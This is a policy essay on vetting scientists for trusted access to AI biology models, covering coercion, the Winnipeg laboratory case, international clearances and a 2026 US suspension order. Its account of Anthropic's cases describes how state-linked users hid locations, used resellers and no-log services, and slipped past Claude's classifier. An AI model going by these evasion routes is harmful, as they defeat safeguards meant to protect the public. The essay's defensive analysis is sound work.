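An AI company can copy the simplest parts of these systems cheaply. The most valuable of these parts is responding promptly when a user's situation at work changes. Such changes are far more common than attacks and much easier to verify.

If Brandt resigns, her approved account should close the same day. The company could arrange this by letting her sign in only through her institute, so she loses both logins together. Checking accounts against the institute's payroll each month would serve as a backup.

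Lapsed affiliations are harder to catch because universities often let people keep an email address after their contract ends. A visiting researcher may leave without anyone telling the office that manages accounts. The company could set each account to expire when the person's contract or project does, and ask a supervisor to confirm every few months that the user still needs it. If the supervisor didn't reply, the account would return to ordinary access.

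A change of job within the institute can also remove the need for access. The Tier 1 guidance recommends dividing staff into those who currently need no access, those who need it only in working hours, and those who need it at any time. If Brandt became a full-time administrator, she would still be trustworthy and employed, but she would have no reason to keep an account she could use to get answers to detailed questions about viruses.

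Under the guidance, a laboratory that receives a visiting trainee can rely on checks by the trainee's home institution, but it can refuse access if it cannot confirm those checks. An AI company could treat Brandt's move to another approved institute in the same way, keeping her account suspended until her new employer had spoken to the old one. She would not need to repeat the whole application.

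Reports from colleagues should usually go to the institute, because the AI company cannot interview Brandt or tell whether the person accusing her is a rival. While investigating, the institute could ask the company to pause her account. NSABB warned that students may be afraid to report senior scientists, so they need to know whom to approach with a concern about their own supervisor.

The National Research Council describes a gentler system that US airline pilots use. A union committee of trained volunteers handles conflicts and stress that make colleagues doubt whether a pilot should be flying. The committee is independent of management, keeps no written records and can refer the pilot to a mental-health professional. A group of senior scientists could do the same for AI users and persuade a troubled colleague to stop using the tier for a while. But this confidentiality is appropriate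 for distress and not for evidence of a planned attack, so the group would need a clear rule for when to tell the authorities.

### Who may see what

The Tier 1 rules do not override federal, state or local laws on employment and privacy. NSABB noted that some state and local laws may prevent employers from using credit checks. An AI company has even less claim to private information, because no regulation requires it to assess anyone. It is safest for each organisation to keep the information it already has a good reason to hold, and to pass on only a decision.

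| Information | Who should hold it | What the AI company should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and project | The institute | Whether the user still qualifies, and until when |
| Criminal and security records | The government, or a background-check firm with the user's consent | Whether the user passed |
| Health | The user's doctor or an occupational health service | Nothing |
| Colleagues' concerns | The institute | A request to pause, restore or close the account |
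| Use of the model | The AI company | It already has this, and can alert the institute to serious concerns |

This arrangement makes it harder to stop a removed user from reapplying through another employer. The institute could say whether an account ended routinely or was closed over a security concern, without giving details. Because being labeled a security concern could damage a scientist's career, the institute should use that label only after a review in which the scientist can answer the allegation. Managers may still avoid using it. The National Research Council mentions fear of being sued as one reason managers fail to act on warning signs.

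Medical information needs the most protection, because scientists who fear losing access may hide illness. Some of that fear comes from misunderstanding the FBI check, which does not exclude people who have depression or bipolar disorder or who have gone into hospital voluntarily. The National Research Council found that many scientists did not understand this. An AI company should therefore state plainly that no one will lose their account because of a diagnosis or treatment.

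People who lose or give up access also need a way to regain it. The National Research Council notes that industry normally lets employees return to safety-sensitive jobs after treatment. The Tier 1 guidance encourages institutions to let people give up access temporarily during a long illness or other leave, and institutions do not have to report these temporary withdrawals to the government.

An AI company could go further and let Brandt pause her own account without giving a reason. If colleagues also used this option for holidays, parental leave and fieldwork, a pause would reveal nothing about her health. The option would not stop someone hiding a plan, but it would let a scientist worried about her own judgement step back without risking her career.

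## Protecting verified scientists' access from states

A foreign government can gain the use of a scientist's account even if she is healthy, honest and content in her job. Suppose a state that wants biological weapons learns that Helen Brandt has trusted access. It could pay her, appeal to her beliefs, have her employer assign her the work, threaten her relatives, or steal her login.

| How the state gets access | What might reveal it | Why the check may miss it |
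|---|---|---|
| Paying the scientist | Credit checks; declarations of outside posts, grants and travel costs | Payment can look like an ordinary academic honour |
| Appealing to her beliefs | Colleagues' reports; declarations of foreign ties | Sympathy for a country is no offence and may leave no record |
| Giving orders through her institution | Checks on who owns, funds and directs it | Her papers are genuine, and she may not know the purpose |
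| Threatening her relatives | Her own report | She may be too afraid to make one |
| Stealing the account | Hardware keys; alerts about unusual use | A patient thief can ask the kind of questions she would ask |

Threats are the hardest to detect because they change nothing that the other checks measure. If someone threatens Brandt's mother tonight, Brandt will still have her doctorate, her clean record and her approved vaccine project tomorrow, and she will log in with her own key. Her requests may also look routine, since the state probably chose her because her job would explain them. A psychologist looking for malice would find none. Unless she tells someone, the only outward sign may be that she seems worried, which could have many other causes.

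Some states pressure people beyond their borders. In May 2026, a New York jury convicted a man of acting as an illegal agent of China by running a covert police station in Manhattan, according to The Bureau's *As Allies Tie China's Police Ministry to Overseas Repression*. That case did not involve scientists, but a government can reach a scientist's relatives much more easily if they still live under its control.

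An attacker can steal a scientist's access without the scientist's cooperation. Anthropic reports that resellers use credentials stolen from real companies and individuals to give Chinese AI developers covert use of its models. Those developers were trying to copy Claude's abilities, and Anthropic saw them target only publicly available models, never Mythos. This is only mildly reassuring while so few accounts are vetted.

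### Undisclosed ties at the Winnipeg laboratory

In July 2019, Canadian police escorted two scientists out of the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which handles Ebola and other viruses that need the highest level of containment. Xiangguo Qiu had worked there since 2003 and her husband, Keding Cheng, since 2006. Both were Canadian citizens originally from China. The year before, Qiu had shared a national innovation award for discovering an Ebola treatment.

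*The Nexus Between Science and National Security in Canada* (2024), a House of Commons committee report, describes the case of Qiu, who worked for the Public Health Agency of Canada. Investigators found that she had applied to the Thousand Talents Program, through which China offers researchers abroad salaries, funding and laboratory space. Her application listed a visiting professorship at an institute of China's military medical academy, but she had left the post off her English CV. She acknowledged that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had paid for her to visit in March 2017 during an approved trip to Beijing, and that the agency did not know about the detour. In 2018 a Chinese vaccine company paid for a trip she had described as a family visit.

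The evidence about Cheng is more mixed. He filled in an application for a regional Chinese talent programme, but investigators could not tell whether he submitted it. He used another employee's passcode to enter the laboratory, and he received vials of mouse protein from China in a package labelled as kitchen utensils.

These findings do not establish that either scientist was working under Chinese orders. One of the most damaging documents is a 2016 award nomination in which an official at the military academy wrote that Qiu had used the Canadian laboratory "as a base to assist China", but nominators have a reason to exaggerate. The laboratory itself sent live Ebola and Henipah viruses to Wuhan in March 2019, so that shipment is not evidence that the couple smuggled anything out.

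The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) went further, concluding in 2020 that Qiu had acted in a way that threatened national security, had lied to its interviewer, and might be induced to disclose sensitive information. The couple's employer revoked their clearances in January 2021 over questions about their loyalty and potential coercion by Beijing, according to paNOW's *MPs chide 'incompetent' health agency over fired National Microbiology Lab scientists* (2024). Questions about potential coercion do not establish that anyone had pressured the couple.

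The agency rejected both scientists' grievances, which alleged that the process had been unfair. In May 2024 the police investigation was still open, and the couple had reportedly moved to China. An employer can reasonably dismiss someone from a sensitive post based on such an assessment, but the assessment is not a criminal verdict.

Some of the warning signs were public. Qiu published a paper with a Chinese major-general in October 2016, and a Chinese agency filed a patent naming her as a contributor a year later. Her employer's security staff learned of the patent only in September 2018. Anyone who had compared her declared work with her publications and patents could have asked about the paper and the patent sooner. A senior technician from the Wuhan institute also received a Secret clearance before he joined her group as a visiting researcher, so working there did not disqualify him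 at the entry check.

The agency first raised the couple's names in August 2018, after CSIS briefed its security staff on the signs of an insider threat. The couple kept full access for more than ten months afterward. Richard Fadden, a former CSIS director, told the committee that managers should have restricted their physical access earlier. The laboratory's former scientific head said nobody had told him to remove the couple, according to the House of Commons of Canada. CSIS's director explained that the concerns had at first seemed administrative.

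An AI company can pause an account with less disruption than a laboratory can lock out a virologist, but the pause works only if nobody lifts it as a courtesy. In a separate Canadian case, a government department cut off an energy scientist's access to its servers in June 2023 while it investigated his links with China. His manager restored his access so that he could finish his retirement paperwork, and prosecutors say he then copied 2,414 files, according to 华侨网's *華裔前聯邦科學家被起訴 情報局6年前介入* (2026). He has not yet stood trial, and there is no evidence that he gave the files to China. His lawyers say staff could open the server without a password and were allowed to take work home.

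### Soviet scientists and the jobs they lost

The scientists of Biopreparat already worked for the Soviet Union, so it did not have to recruit them. Anthropic notes that Ken Alibek, the programme's first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned its offensive purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. Questioning the junior scientists would therefore not have revealed that purpose.

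To detect such a programme, a company would have to examine the institution. It could ask who pays for the work, whether the military directs it, and whether the scientists are allowed to publish their results and receive foreign visitors. The answers would not be conclusive, since defensive laboratories also take military money and keep secrets.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost their status and much of their pay. They had worked under state orders, and Western governments now feared that other countries would hire them. There were reports in the 1990s that Iran had approached some of the biologists. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which from 1994 paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

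Nobody knows how many scientists would have gone abroad without the grants, so nobody can say how many the grants kept at home. Critics also worried that the money would help keep weapons institutes open. But people with rare skills are easier to recruit when they have no salary, and the scheme addressed this risk, which vetting does not. If Brandt's institute closes, ending her AI access would make her less useful to a hostile employer, but a government that wants to protect her from such employers might also have to help her find a good job.

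### Ahmadreza Djalali and Rauf Ahmad

Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian-born specialist in disaster medicine who lived in Sweden, travelled to Iran in 2016 at the invitation of universities there. Security agents arrested him, and in 2017 a court sentenced him to death for spying for Israel. He denies spying and says Iran imprisoned him because he had refused a request from Iranian intelligence to gather information in Europe. He also says interrogators threatened his family to make him confess.

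Djalali's arrest and sentence are established facts, but the claim that Iranian intelligence approached him rests on his word. United Nations experts have called his detention arbitrary, but that is a judgement about how Iran treated him and does not confirm the approach. If his account is true, a check the day before his flight would have found a respected researcher with nothing to hide, and he later refused to cooperate and suffered terribly for it. Designers of access schemes should not assume that everyone would refuse.

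Al-Qaeda had no courts or prisons to threaten a scientist with, so it needed a willing one. Around 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, recruited Rauf Ahmad, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research body, to help it obtain anthrax. After invading Afghanistan in 2001, American forces found letters describing his visits to scientific meetings and laboratories in Europe. There is no public evidence that he obtained a dangerous strain. Pakistan detained and questioned him but released him without charge, so no court has tested the evidence against him.

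Ahmad was useful to al-Qaeda because his real job gave him a reason to attend conferences and talk to specialists. The job would also have helped him pass a check of his credentials. Asking who was paying for his travel might have been more useful than that check, provided that someone verified the answer, and it would also have been useful in the Winnipeg case.

### Anthropic's five cases

None of these people had an AI model to consult. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for work that the company said could support biological weapons development. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries.

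| Research | Affiliation | What drew or raised concern | What Claude provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Described as civilian, but planned for a military institute | Classifier blocked a grant application | Nothing at first; later, editing of research papers |
| Avian influenza | A credible research institution outside the US | Hidden location and identity; plans for a more dangerous virus | Mostly clerical help from weak models |
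| Orthopoxviruses | A state-associated infectious-disease laboratory | Account linked to others that Anthropic had banned | A complete grant application |
| Animal venoms | A state-supported programme | Hidden location; the dual-use nature of the toxins | Help building a collection of toxins and a tool for designing new ones |
| Toxins and a viral protein | A national research programme | Requests to keep progress reports vague | Help with redesigning toxins and writing reports |

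The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and notified governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. Some of the platform's users had connected through a service that kept no record of their conversations, which made them harder to detect.

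In later papers, the project's researchers stressed that changes to the virus had removed abilities, although the original application had proposed adding them. The project may have changed direction, or the researchers may have changed how they described it. The files Anthropic saw suggested that the influenza group probably had physical samples of the virus, so its plans probably went beyond computer work.

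Claude's classifier did little to stop the last three projects. Anthropic says it designed the classifier mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, but these scientists were working on new compounds or weakening a virus. The venom researcher was openly looking for painkillers and antidepressants. In the toxin case, the strongest sign of concealment was the user's request that Claude obscure which toxin and viral protein the progress reports described. But scientists also hide such details from rivals, and sometimes from their own funders.

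Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It banned the users in both toxin cases because they were in places where it does not offer Claude, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody had announced a plan to kill people "in a comic book kind of way".

### The scepticism the cases met

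Some coverage ignored this uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated as fact that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons. Anthropic had also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* called all of them potentially concerning, but Anthropic had said most were ordinary civilian science.

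Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thinks it is impossible to tell from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him as saying that the pathogens cause disease naturally in various parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military affiliation is not suspicious in itself either, since the US armed forces also fund research on infections that threaten their troops.

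The users' concealment is also ambiguous evidence. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says these users may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert made the same point to Gounder. Anthropic blocks whole countries, so a cancer researcher in one of them has to hide her location as carefully as a weapons scientist does. A hidden location is therefore much weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would be if the user could have signed up openly.

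Two former US officials who reviewed the report before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes beyond Anthropic's conclusion. Susan Monarez, a former director of the CDC, said the cases supported fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building pathogens.

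Weber and Koblentz disagree partly about what to assume when the evidence is incomplete. Weber believes Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited weapons, so he treats covert work by state scientists there as a likely part of that effort. Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's funding and other evidence of an active programme before concluding that. Koblentz's approach is better for judging a person, and Weber's may be better for deciding how much risk to take with a country. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic holds the conversations and has not named the institutions.

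### Whether vetting would have admitted them

None of these users had been vetted for a trusted-access tier. They used public models, often through intermediaries, so their cases are not failures of vetting. The cases are still a useful test of it, because these users resemble the people vetters would have to judge.

If the scientists had applied honestly, their location alone would probably have disqualified most of them. Anthropic's life-science programme began with organisations in the United States, and the company does not serve the countries some of these users worked in. The reseller platforms would have failed too, because they hide their customers and so could not have explained who would use the account.

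Without the rule about location, several of the applications would have looked strong. The applicants were working scientists, some with state funding, access to high-containment laboratories and detailed research plans. The influenza researcher had a credible institution, and the venom researcher had a medical purpose. Checks on identity, qualifications and employment would have helped their applications. The chikungunya project might have been rejected because of its military institute, but only if the applicant disclosed it or someone read the plan closely enough to notice.

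An approved institute could also do the work on a state's behalf. For example, one of these laboratories could pay a university in an approved country to do part of the toxin project. The university's staff could pass every check and ask a stronger model the same questions. A reviewer would need to know who paid for the project, who would receive the results, and whether the people approving the work knew which toxin it involved.

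Vetting would still have given Anthropic a confirmed name and employer, which it lacked in these cases. It could then have asked the employer about the vague progress reports. A state's scientists might also have used another company's model rather than risk exposure.

As companies restrict more of their biological capabilities to vetted users, states will have more reason to target scientists who are already approved. A verified virologist's account would be much harder to replace than the cheap false accounts in Anthropic's cases, so a state might spend far more on paying or threatening the virologist.

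### Declaring foreign ties

An institute can begin by asking every approved user each year about outside posts, research money, applications to talent programmes, patents, and travel that someone else paid for. The questions should cover honorary posts, because Qiu described one of her listed positions at the Wuhan institute as honorary. The AI company needs to know only that the institute has reviewed the answers.

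Scientists can lie in their declarations, so the institute should check a sample against published papers, patents and conference programmes. It should search in the languages its scientists work in, since a post may be listed only on a CV in one of those languages. A false declaration also gives the institute a clear reason to end a scientist's access, without having to prove what the scientist meant to do.

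The rule should penalise scientists for concealing foreign ties but allow most of the ties themselves. Canada's health agency had approved a trip for Qiu to train staff at the Wuhan institute, so working with Chinese scientists was part of her job. If managers count each foreign co-author against a scientist, scientists will either leave ties out of their disclosures or stop collaborating. Outbreak research needs that collaboration because viruses often emerge in countries that have poor relations with other governments.

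### Reporting pressure safely

Brandt may be the only one who knows that someone has threatened her family, so the most important protection against coercion is a person she can tell. That person should be outside her chain of command, in case the pressure comes through her institution. An AI company is poorly suited to this role because it cannot protect anyone's relatives. A national security service might be able to, at least in her own country, so the person she tells should know how to reach one quickly.

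A scientist who is being threatened will stay silent if she expects to lose her job for reporting it. The institute could promise that if she reports promptly, it will only pause her AI access, unless she has already helped the people threatening her. The contact she reports to should also explain at the start what they would have to pass on, so that she knows the limits of confidentiality before she discloses anything.

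Pausing a coerced scientist's access could endanger her if the people threatening her are watching the account's output. On Claude, for example, users can see when they are switched to a weaker model. The voluntary pauses that would keep illness private could also give her a believable explanation for losing access. The company should not tell her that it has acted on a report, because the people threatening her might see the message.

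Training is cheap and may also prompt reports about colleagues. The Winnipeg concerns first reached CSIS after a single briefing for security staff. The parliamentary committee recommended warning the wider scientific community about foreign interference and thought it worth studying a permanent liaison between CSIS and the health agency. Briefings can also produce bad reports if they encourage people to watch their foreign-born colleagues, so trainers should describe the conduct to look for, such as an undeclared trip or a visitor left unescorted.

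### Travelling with access

A company could switch every approved account back to ordinary access whenever its user leaves the countries where she normally works. Brandt would leave her hardware key at home, and she could truthfully tell anyone who detained her that she could not open the account. If the rule covered holidays in France as well as conferences in Tehran, it would not single out people with family in particular countries.

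The rule would inconvenience scientists who investigate outbreaks abroad, and they may need the model most urgently while they are away. The company could let an institute arrange temporary access for a named project, from a known laboratory and with a second person's approval. The institute should also ask for the full itinerary and who is paying for the trip. Qiu's employer approved her trip to Beijing, but the Wuhan visit and its sponsor came to light only later.

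Travel rules would not stop a state from letting Brandt go home while holding her brother to coerce her. She would then use the account from her own desk, under her own name, and the coercion might come to light only if she reported it or someone carefully reviewed her questions.

### Why nationality is a poor substitute

Refusing everyone from countries that run weapons programmes would be simpler, and Weber wants to deny advanced models to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. There is a good case for this when they work in laboratories those governments control, because the government can give them orders they may be unable to refuse. But that case depends on where a scientist works and lives, so it does not apply in the same way to a Chinese virologist who has spent twenty years in Toronto.

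A nationality rule would also have missed most of the people in this account. Qiu and Cheng were Canadian citizens. Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, had worked for an Australian intelligence agency. To exclude Qiu and Cheng, an institute would have had to screen people by birthplace, which would in effect be ethnic discrimination. A birthplace rule would also exclude someone like Djalali, who says he refused to spy for the country where he was born.

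Suppose that 1,000 of a tier's 10,000 scientists have close relatives in a country that pressures emigrants, and that two of the 1,000 would give in. Excluding all 1,000 would remove those two along with 998 people who had done nothing wrong. The same state could still use money to recruit from the other 9,000, and would do so if it knew about the rule.

Family ties do increase a person's exposure to threats, and ignoring this would not help Brandt if she had a sister in such a country. An institute can use what it knows about her ties to offer protection, such as a private security briefing before she travels and a contact who already knows her situation. It should offer the same help to every user, since many will have ties that no form records.

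Canada's health minister told the committee that the Winnipeg conduct reflected on Qiu and Cheng "and only them". The committee nonetheless recommended ending government research collaboration with individuals, as well as organisations, in China across ten fields, including life sciences and AI. It also made a narrower recommendation, to add the Wuhan institute and the Thousand Talents Program to a government list of research organisations that need extra scrutiny. This is easier to defend because a scientist is questioned about choices she has made and can answer for. The list must still be accurate and open to challenge, because a wrong entry would burden everyone who has worked at that institution.

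Profiling also weakens the protection that coerced scientists need most, which is being able to report the coercion safely. If Brandt's Iranian or Chinese colleagues believe they will lose their access for any mention of home, they won't tell anyone when a caller threatens their parents.

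## Verifying scientists in other countries

Nationality is poor evidence of what a scientist will do, but borders still limit what a company can find out about her. Suppose a virologist named Esther Mutua was born in Kenya and earned her doctorate there. She now works at a university in Canada on a virus that the Canadian government restricts, and she applies to a US company for trusted access, giving only accurate information.

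The company can check her identity fairly easily by comparing her face with her Kenyan passport photo. Her Canadian university can confirm her job, and anyone can look up her papers. Her old university can confirm her doctorate if its records office replies to emails from foreign companies.

Mutua's trustworthiness is much harder to check from abroad. A former supervisor in Nairobi may know why she left, the Kenyan police may have a record of her, and Canadian officials may have looked into her past. But the company can't consult any of their files. She could send it a Kenyan police certificate herself, but its staff would need to know what a genuine one looks like and what the Kenyan police usually record.

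### What a Canadian clearance shows

The best available evidence about Mutua is probably her Canadian security clearance, which she needs because of the virus she works on. Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015), officials check police intelligence, her criminal record and her credit, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service assesses her. The minister must also consider whether somebody could induce her to help cause harm. This goes further than the US security risk assessment, which mainly checks for a fixed list of disqualifying facts.

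Canada asks for more from foreign nationals. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosecurity*, they must supply a CV and police records from every jurisdiction where they have lived in the past five years, and officials may need to consult the applicant's home country. But the agency requires police records only from places that provide them, and if Mutua moved to Canada six years ago, she would not need one from Kenya.

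Two people with the same clearance may have supplied different evidence to get it. Since January 2024, new applicants have had to submit a birth certificate and police records for any foreign address, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Changes to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act security clearance application process* (2024). A Canadian who returned from abroad and got a clearance in 2023 may have submitted neither, and that clearance could remain valid until 2028.

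Consulting a scientist's home country can also do harm. If she has fled a repressive government, officials there could learn from the enquiry where she works, and they might invent a bad report about her.

Mutua can easily keep her clearance when she changes jobs within Canada, because it belongs to her and a new laboratory only has to endorse her need for access. If the government revokes the clearance, it must tell every licensed institution that has endorsed her. An American AI company is not one of those institutions, so it would have to rely on her university to inform it.

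### Whether another country would accept it

Suppose Mutua takes a job in Australia. The Australian Department of Health's *SSBA Standards* (2022), the country's rules for security-sensitive biological agents, set out three separate checks. Her employer checks her identity documents and assesses her qualifications and experience. A government service called AusCheck arranges the background check, which covers relevant criminal offences and any known links to terrorism or other politically motivated violence.

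Her Canadian clearance would not exempt her from any of this. According to the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *SSBA* (2026), only people with certain current Australian security clearances are exempt from the background check. The criminal part of the check covers Australia's national records, so it might miss a conviction in Kenya or Canada.

The check can take six to eight weeks and is valid for two years, according to AusCheck's *Apply for a National Health Security (NHS) background check*. If Mutua then moves to another Australian laboratory, the new laboratory can ask AusCheck for her result with her consent. AusCheck normally gives the new employer only the result, and discloses her offences only if she has three or more relevant ones from the past ten years, none of which led to a prison sentence. The same service would be useful to an AI company, but Australia provides it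 only to laboratories in its own scheme.

In Britain, Mutua would get no personal clearance for her work with the virus. Under the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, the police can require a laboratory to list everyone with access to dangerous pathogens, including each person's nationality. After that, anyone the laboratory wants to add must normally wait 30 days. A minister can bar a named person on national security grounds, and that person can appeal to a special commission. If the minister doesn't bar Mutua, she can start work, but she has no certificate to show an AI company.

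Britain also restricts what some foreigners may study or research. This is closer to what an AI company does because it concerns knowledge, not material. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry, explains in *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* how applicants get a certificate from it. Mutua would have to describe her studies, jobs, publications, research and funding, and name two referees. Officials compare her answers with academic and official records, and treat anything they can't confirm as false. A decision takes at least 30 working days. She would have to apply again if her employer, job title or research changed.

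Many of her colleagues would not have to apply. The UK government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts nationals of 38 countries, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. If Mutua became a Canadian citizen and used her Canadian passport, she would be exempt too, even if her research stayed the same.

| Scheme | Who decides | How long approval lasts | Effect of another country's clearance |
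|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's pathogen clearance | The minister | Up to five years | May support an application |
| Australia's background check | The employer, after a government check | Up to two years | None |
| UK pathogen law | The laboratory, unless a minister bars someone | No personal approval | None |
| UK Academic Technology Approval Scheme | The foreign ministry | The course or project, while the visa is valid | None; exemptions depend on nationality or immigration status |

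None of these schemes accepts another country's clearance in place of its own check. Canada must, however, consider a foreign refusal, suspension or revocation and the reason for it, so a foreign refusal can count for more than a foreign clearance. This rule is cautious, but it could spread one country's mistake to another. An AI company that adopted it should ask Mutua for her side before relying on a foreign refusal.

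### Substitutes for a shared registry

No international credential registry lets a company check whether Mutua has a clearance somewhere. Scientists already use several systems to prove things about themselves across borders, but most were built for purposes with much lower stakes.

| System | Identity | Affiliation | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| University login federation | As reliable as the university's own check | Strong while the login works | No evidence |
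| ORCID identifier | Weak, because anyone can register | Useful when an institution added the entry | No evidence |
| Researcher passport | Depends on who issued it | A signed statement from an institution | At most, approval for a particular use, usually of data |
| Customer screening for synthetic DNA | The supplier's own check | The supplier's own check | Some evidence that an order had a legitimate purpose |

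A login federation lets people sign in to outside services with their university account. A network called eduGAIN links national federations, so Mutua could prove to an American company that a Canadian university currently recognises her. But a librarian or an undergraduate may have the same kind of login, and many companies, hospitals and government laboratories don't belong to any federation.

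OpenAI already treats a university account as insufficient. Its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that approval for one group does not cover every other department or laboratory whose members have a university email address.

ORCID gives each researcher a permanent number that distinguishes them from others with the same name. Researchers can add jobs and papers to their own records, but universities and publishers can add them too, and the record shows who added each one. It would be hard for an impostor to quickly build a long record of entries added by publishers. The company should require applicants to sign in to their ORCID accounts, because anyone can copy a researcher's number from a published paper.

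The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards group, designed its researcher passport for sharing sensitive genetic data. The passport is a digital file containing "visas", which are statements signed by different organisations. Mutua's university could sign one about her job, and a committee that controls a set of patient data could sign another approving her to use it. A company could check the signatures and decide which organisations to believe.

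This format is the most promising for an AI tier, because the Canadian government could add a visa confirming that Mutua has a current clearance without revealing the evidence behind it. The government would have to agree to issue such visas and withdraw them promptly. The passport can only record judgements that somebody has made, and a committee that approved her to study patient records would have considered privacy rather than weapons.

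Synthetic-DNA suppliers ask questions closer to the AI company's. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen both the sequence and the customer, and look more closely when an order could be dangerous. If Mutua's laboratory has a history of such orders, a supplier has some evidence that the laboratory does real research. Suppliers would need her institution's consent to share that evidence, and a computational biologist may never have ordered any DNA. A customer can also use somebody else's credentials, as Larry Wayne Harris did to buy plague bacteria.

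These systems work better together, because an impostor would have to deceive several organisations. A company could use Mutua's passport to establish her identity, a university login to confirm that she is still employed, and a signed statement from her institution to confirm her role and clearance.

Leaving the records with separate organisations is also more secure, because a single international list of people with dangerous skills and fuller AI access would be very useful to a state looking for scientists to bribe or threaten.

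### The order against foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, the US government used a much cruder test when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter ordering the suspension.

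Anthropic did not explain why it could not exclude only foreigners, but a company that has never asked its users for proof of citizenship would have no quick way to do so. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that AI developers and their customers now needed to consider controls to establish users' nationality. Vetting made no difference under the order, which would have cut off a thoroughly checked scientist like Mutua along with everybody else.

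The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the administration was worried about misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere. Neither account mentions biology, although biologists lost access too.

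The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that the American companies Cisco and Dragos, an industrial-security company, could still use Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost the access Anthropic had promised it. ENISA is a public body with a defensive purpose, so a credential check would probably not have excluded it.

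On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions would get it, and Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah noted that the administration had not revealed how it would vet them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

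Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the department lifted its controls on both models. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would begin restoring access the next day (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

The restrictions lasted 18 days, a short interruption for most laboratories but one that could be serious during an outbreak. A foreign institute that depends on an American model can lose access overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. It therefore needs a plan for working without the model, even if its scientists have passed vetting.

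### GPT-Rosalind and the British laboratory

By 6 June, less than a week before the US government's order restricting Anthropic's models, OpenAI had opened applications for the preview version of GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations outside the United States, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The September change described earlier ended the preview. The order named only Anthropic's models, so it did not test how OpenAI would have separated foreign users from American ones.

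OpenAI applies the same published conditions everywhere, but they are easier to meet in some places than in others. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) features one foreign customer, Novo Nordisk, a large Danish drug company with plenty of staff to handle an application. Other organisations need a business agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI offers academic laboratories a separate plan with some free places, but only at US universities. Mutua's former colleagues in Nairobi could apply as an organisation but not through that plan.

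OpenAI also now divides Rosalind into two tiers. Discovery covers everyday scientific work under stricter monitoring, and Research supports "frontier biological work". An organisation approved for Discovery needs another review before moving to Research. OpenAI could therefore start a foreign institution it knows little about with less access, although it has not said that it uses the tiers this way.

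A government can make a foreign institution much easier to verify by vouching for it. In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will work to detect biological threats and develop vaccines and treatments (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). According to the government's description, reproduced by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will have £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised trusted access to their models and up to £200 million more, mostly in computing and model credits, while Google DeepMind will only "look to provide" trusted access.

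The companies can be confident about who set up the laboratory and what it is for, but they still need to know who works there. The government has not described how the laboratory will vet its staff, and British pathogen law would not give staff members a personal clearance. The laboratory will probably recruit abroad, so it will have the same difficulty verifying a Kenyan doctorate as an American company would. It could also lose access if the US government issued another order like the one in June without exempting it.

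### Scientists in poorer countries

A laboratory in Nairobi may do equally valuable work but have no government that can negotiate access for it. It may also have no login federation, no full-time security officer and no money for a business agreement. If a company refuses every applicant it can't fully check, it will mostly refuse honest scientists whose countries keep poor records. The British rule that unconfirmed information counts as false would be particularly hard on someone whose university lost its archive in a war.

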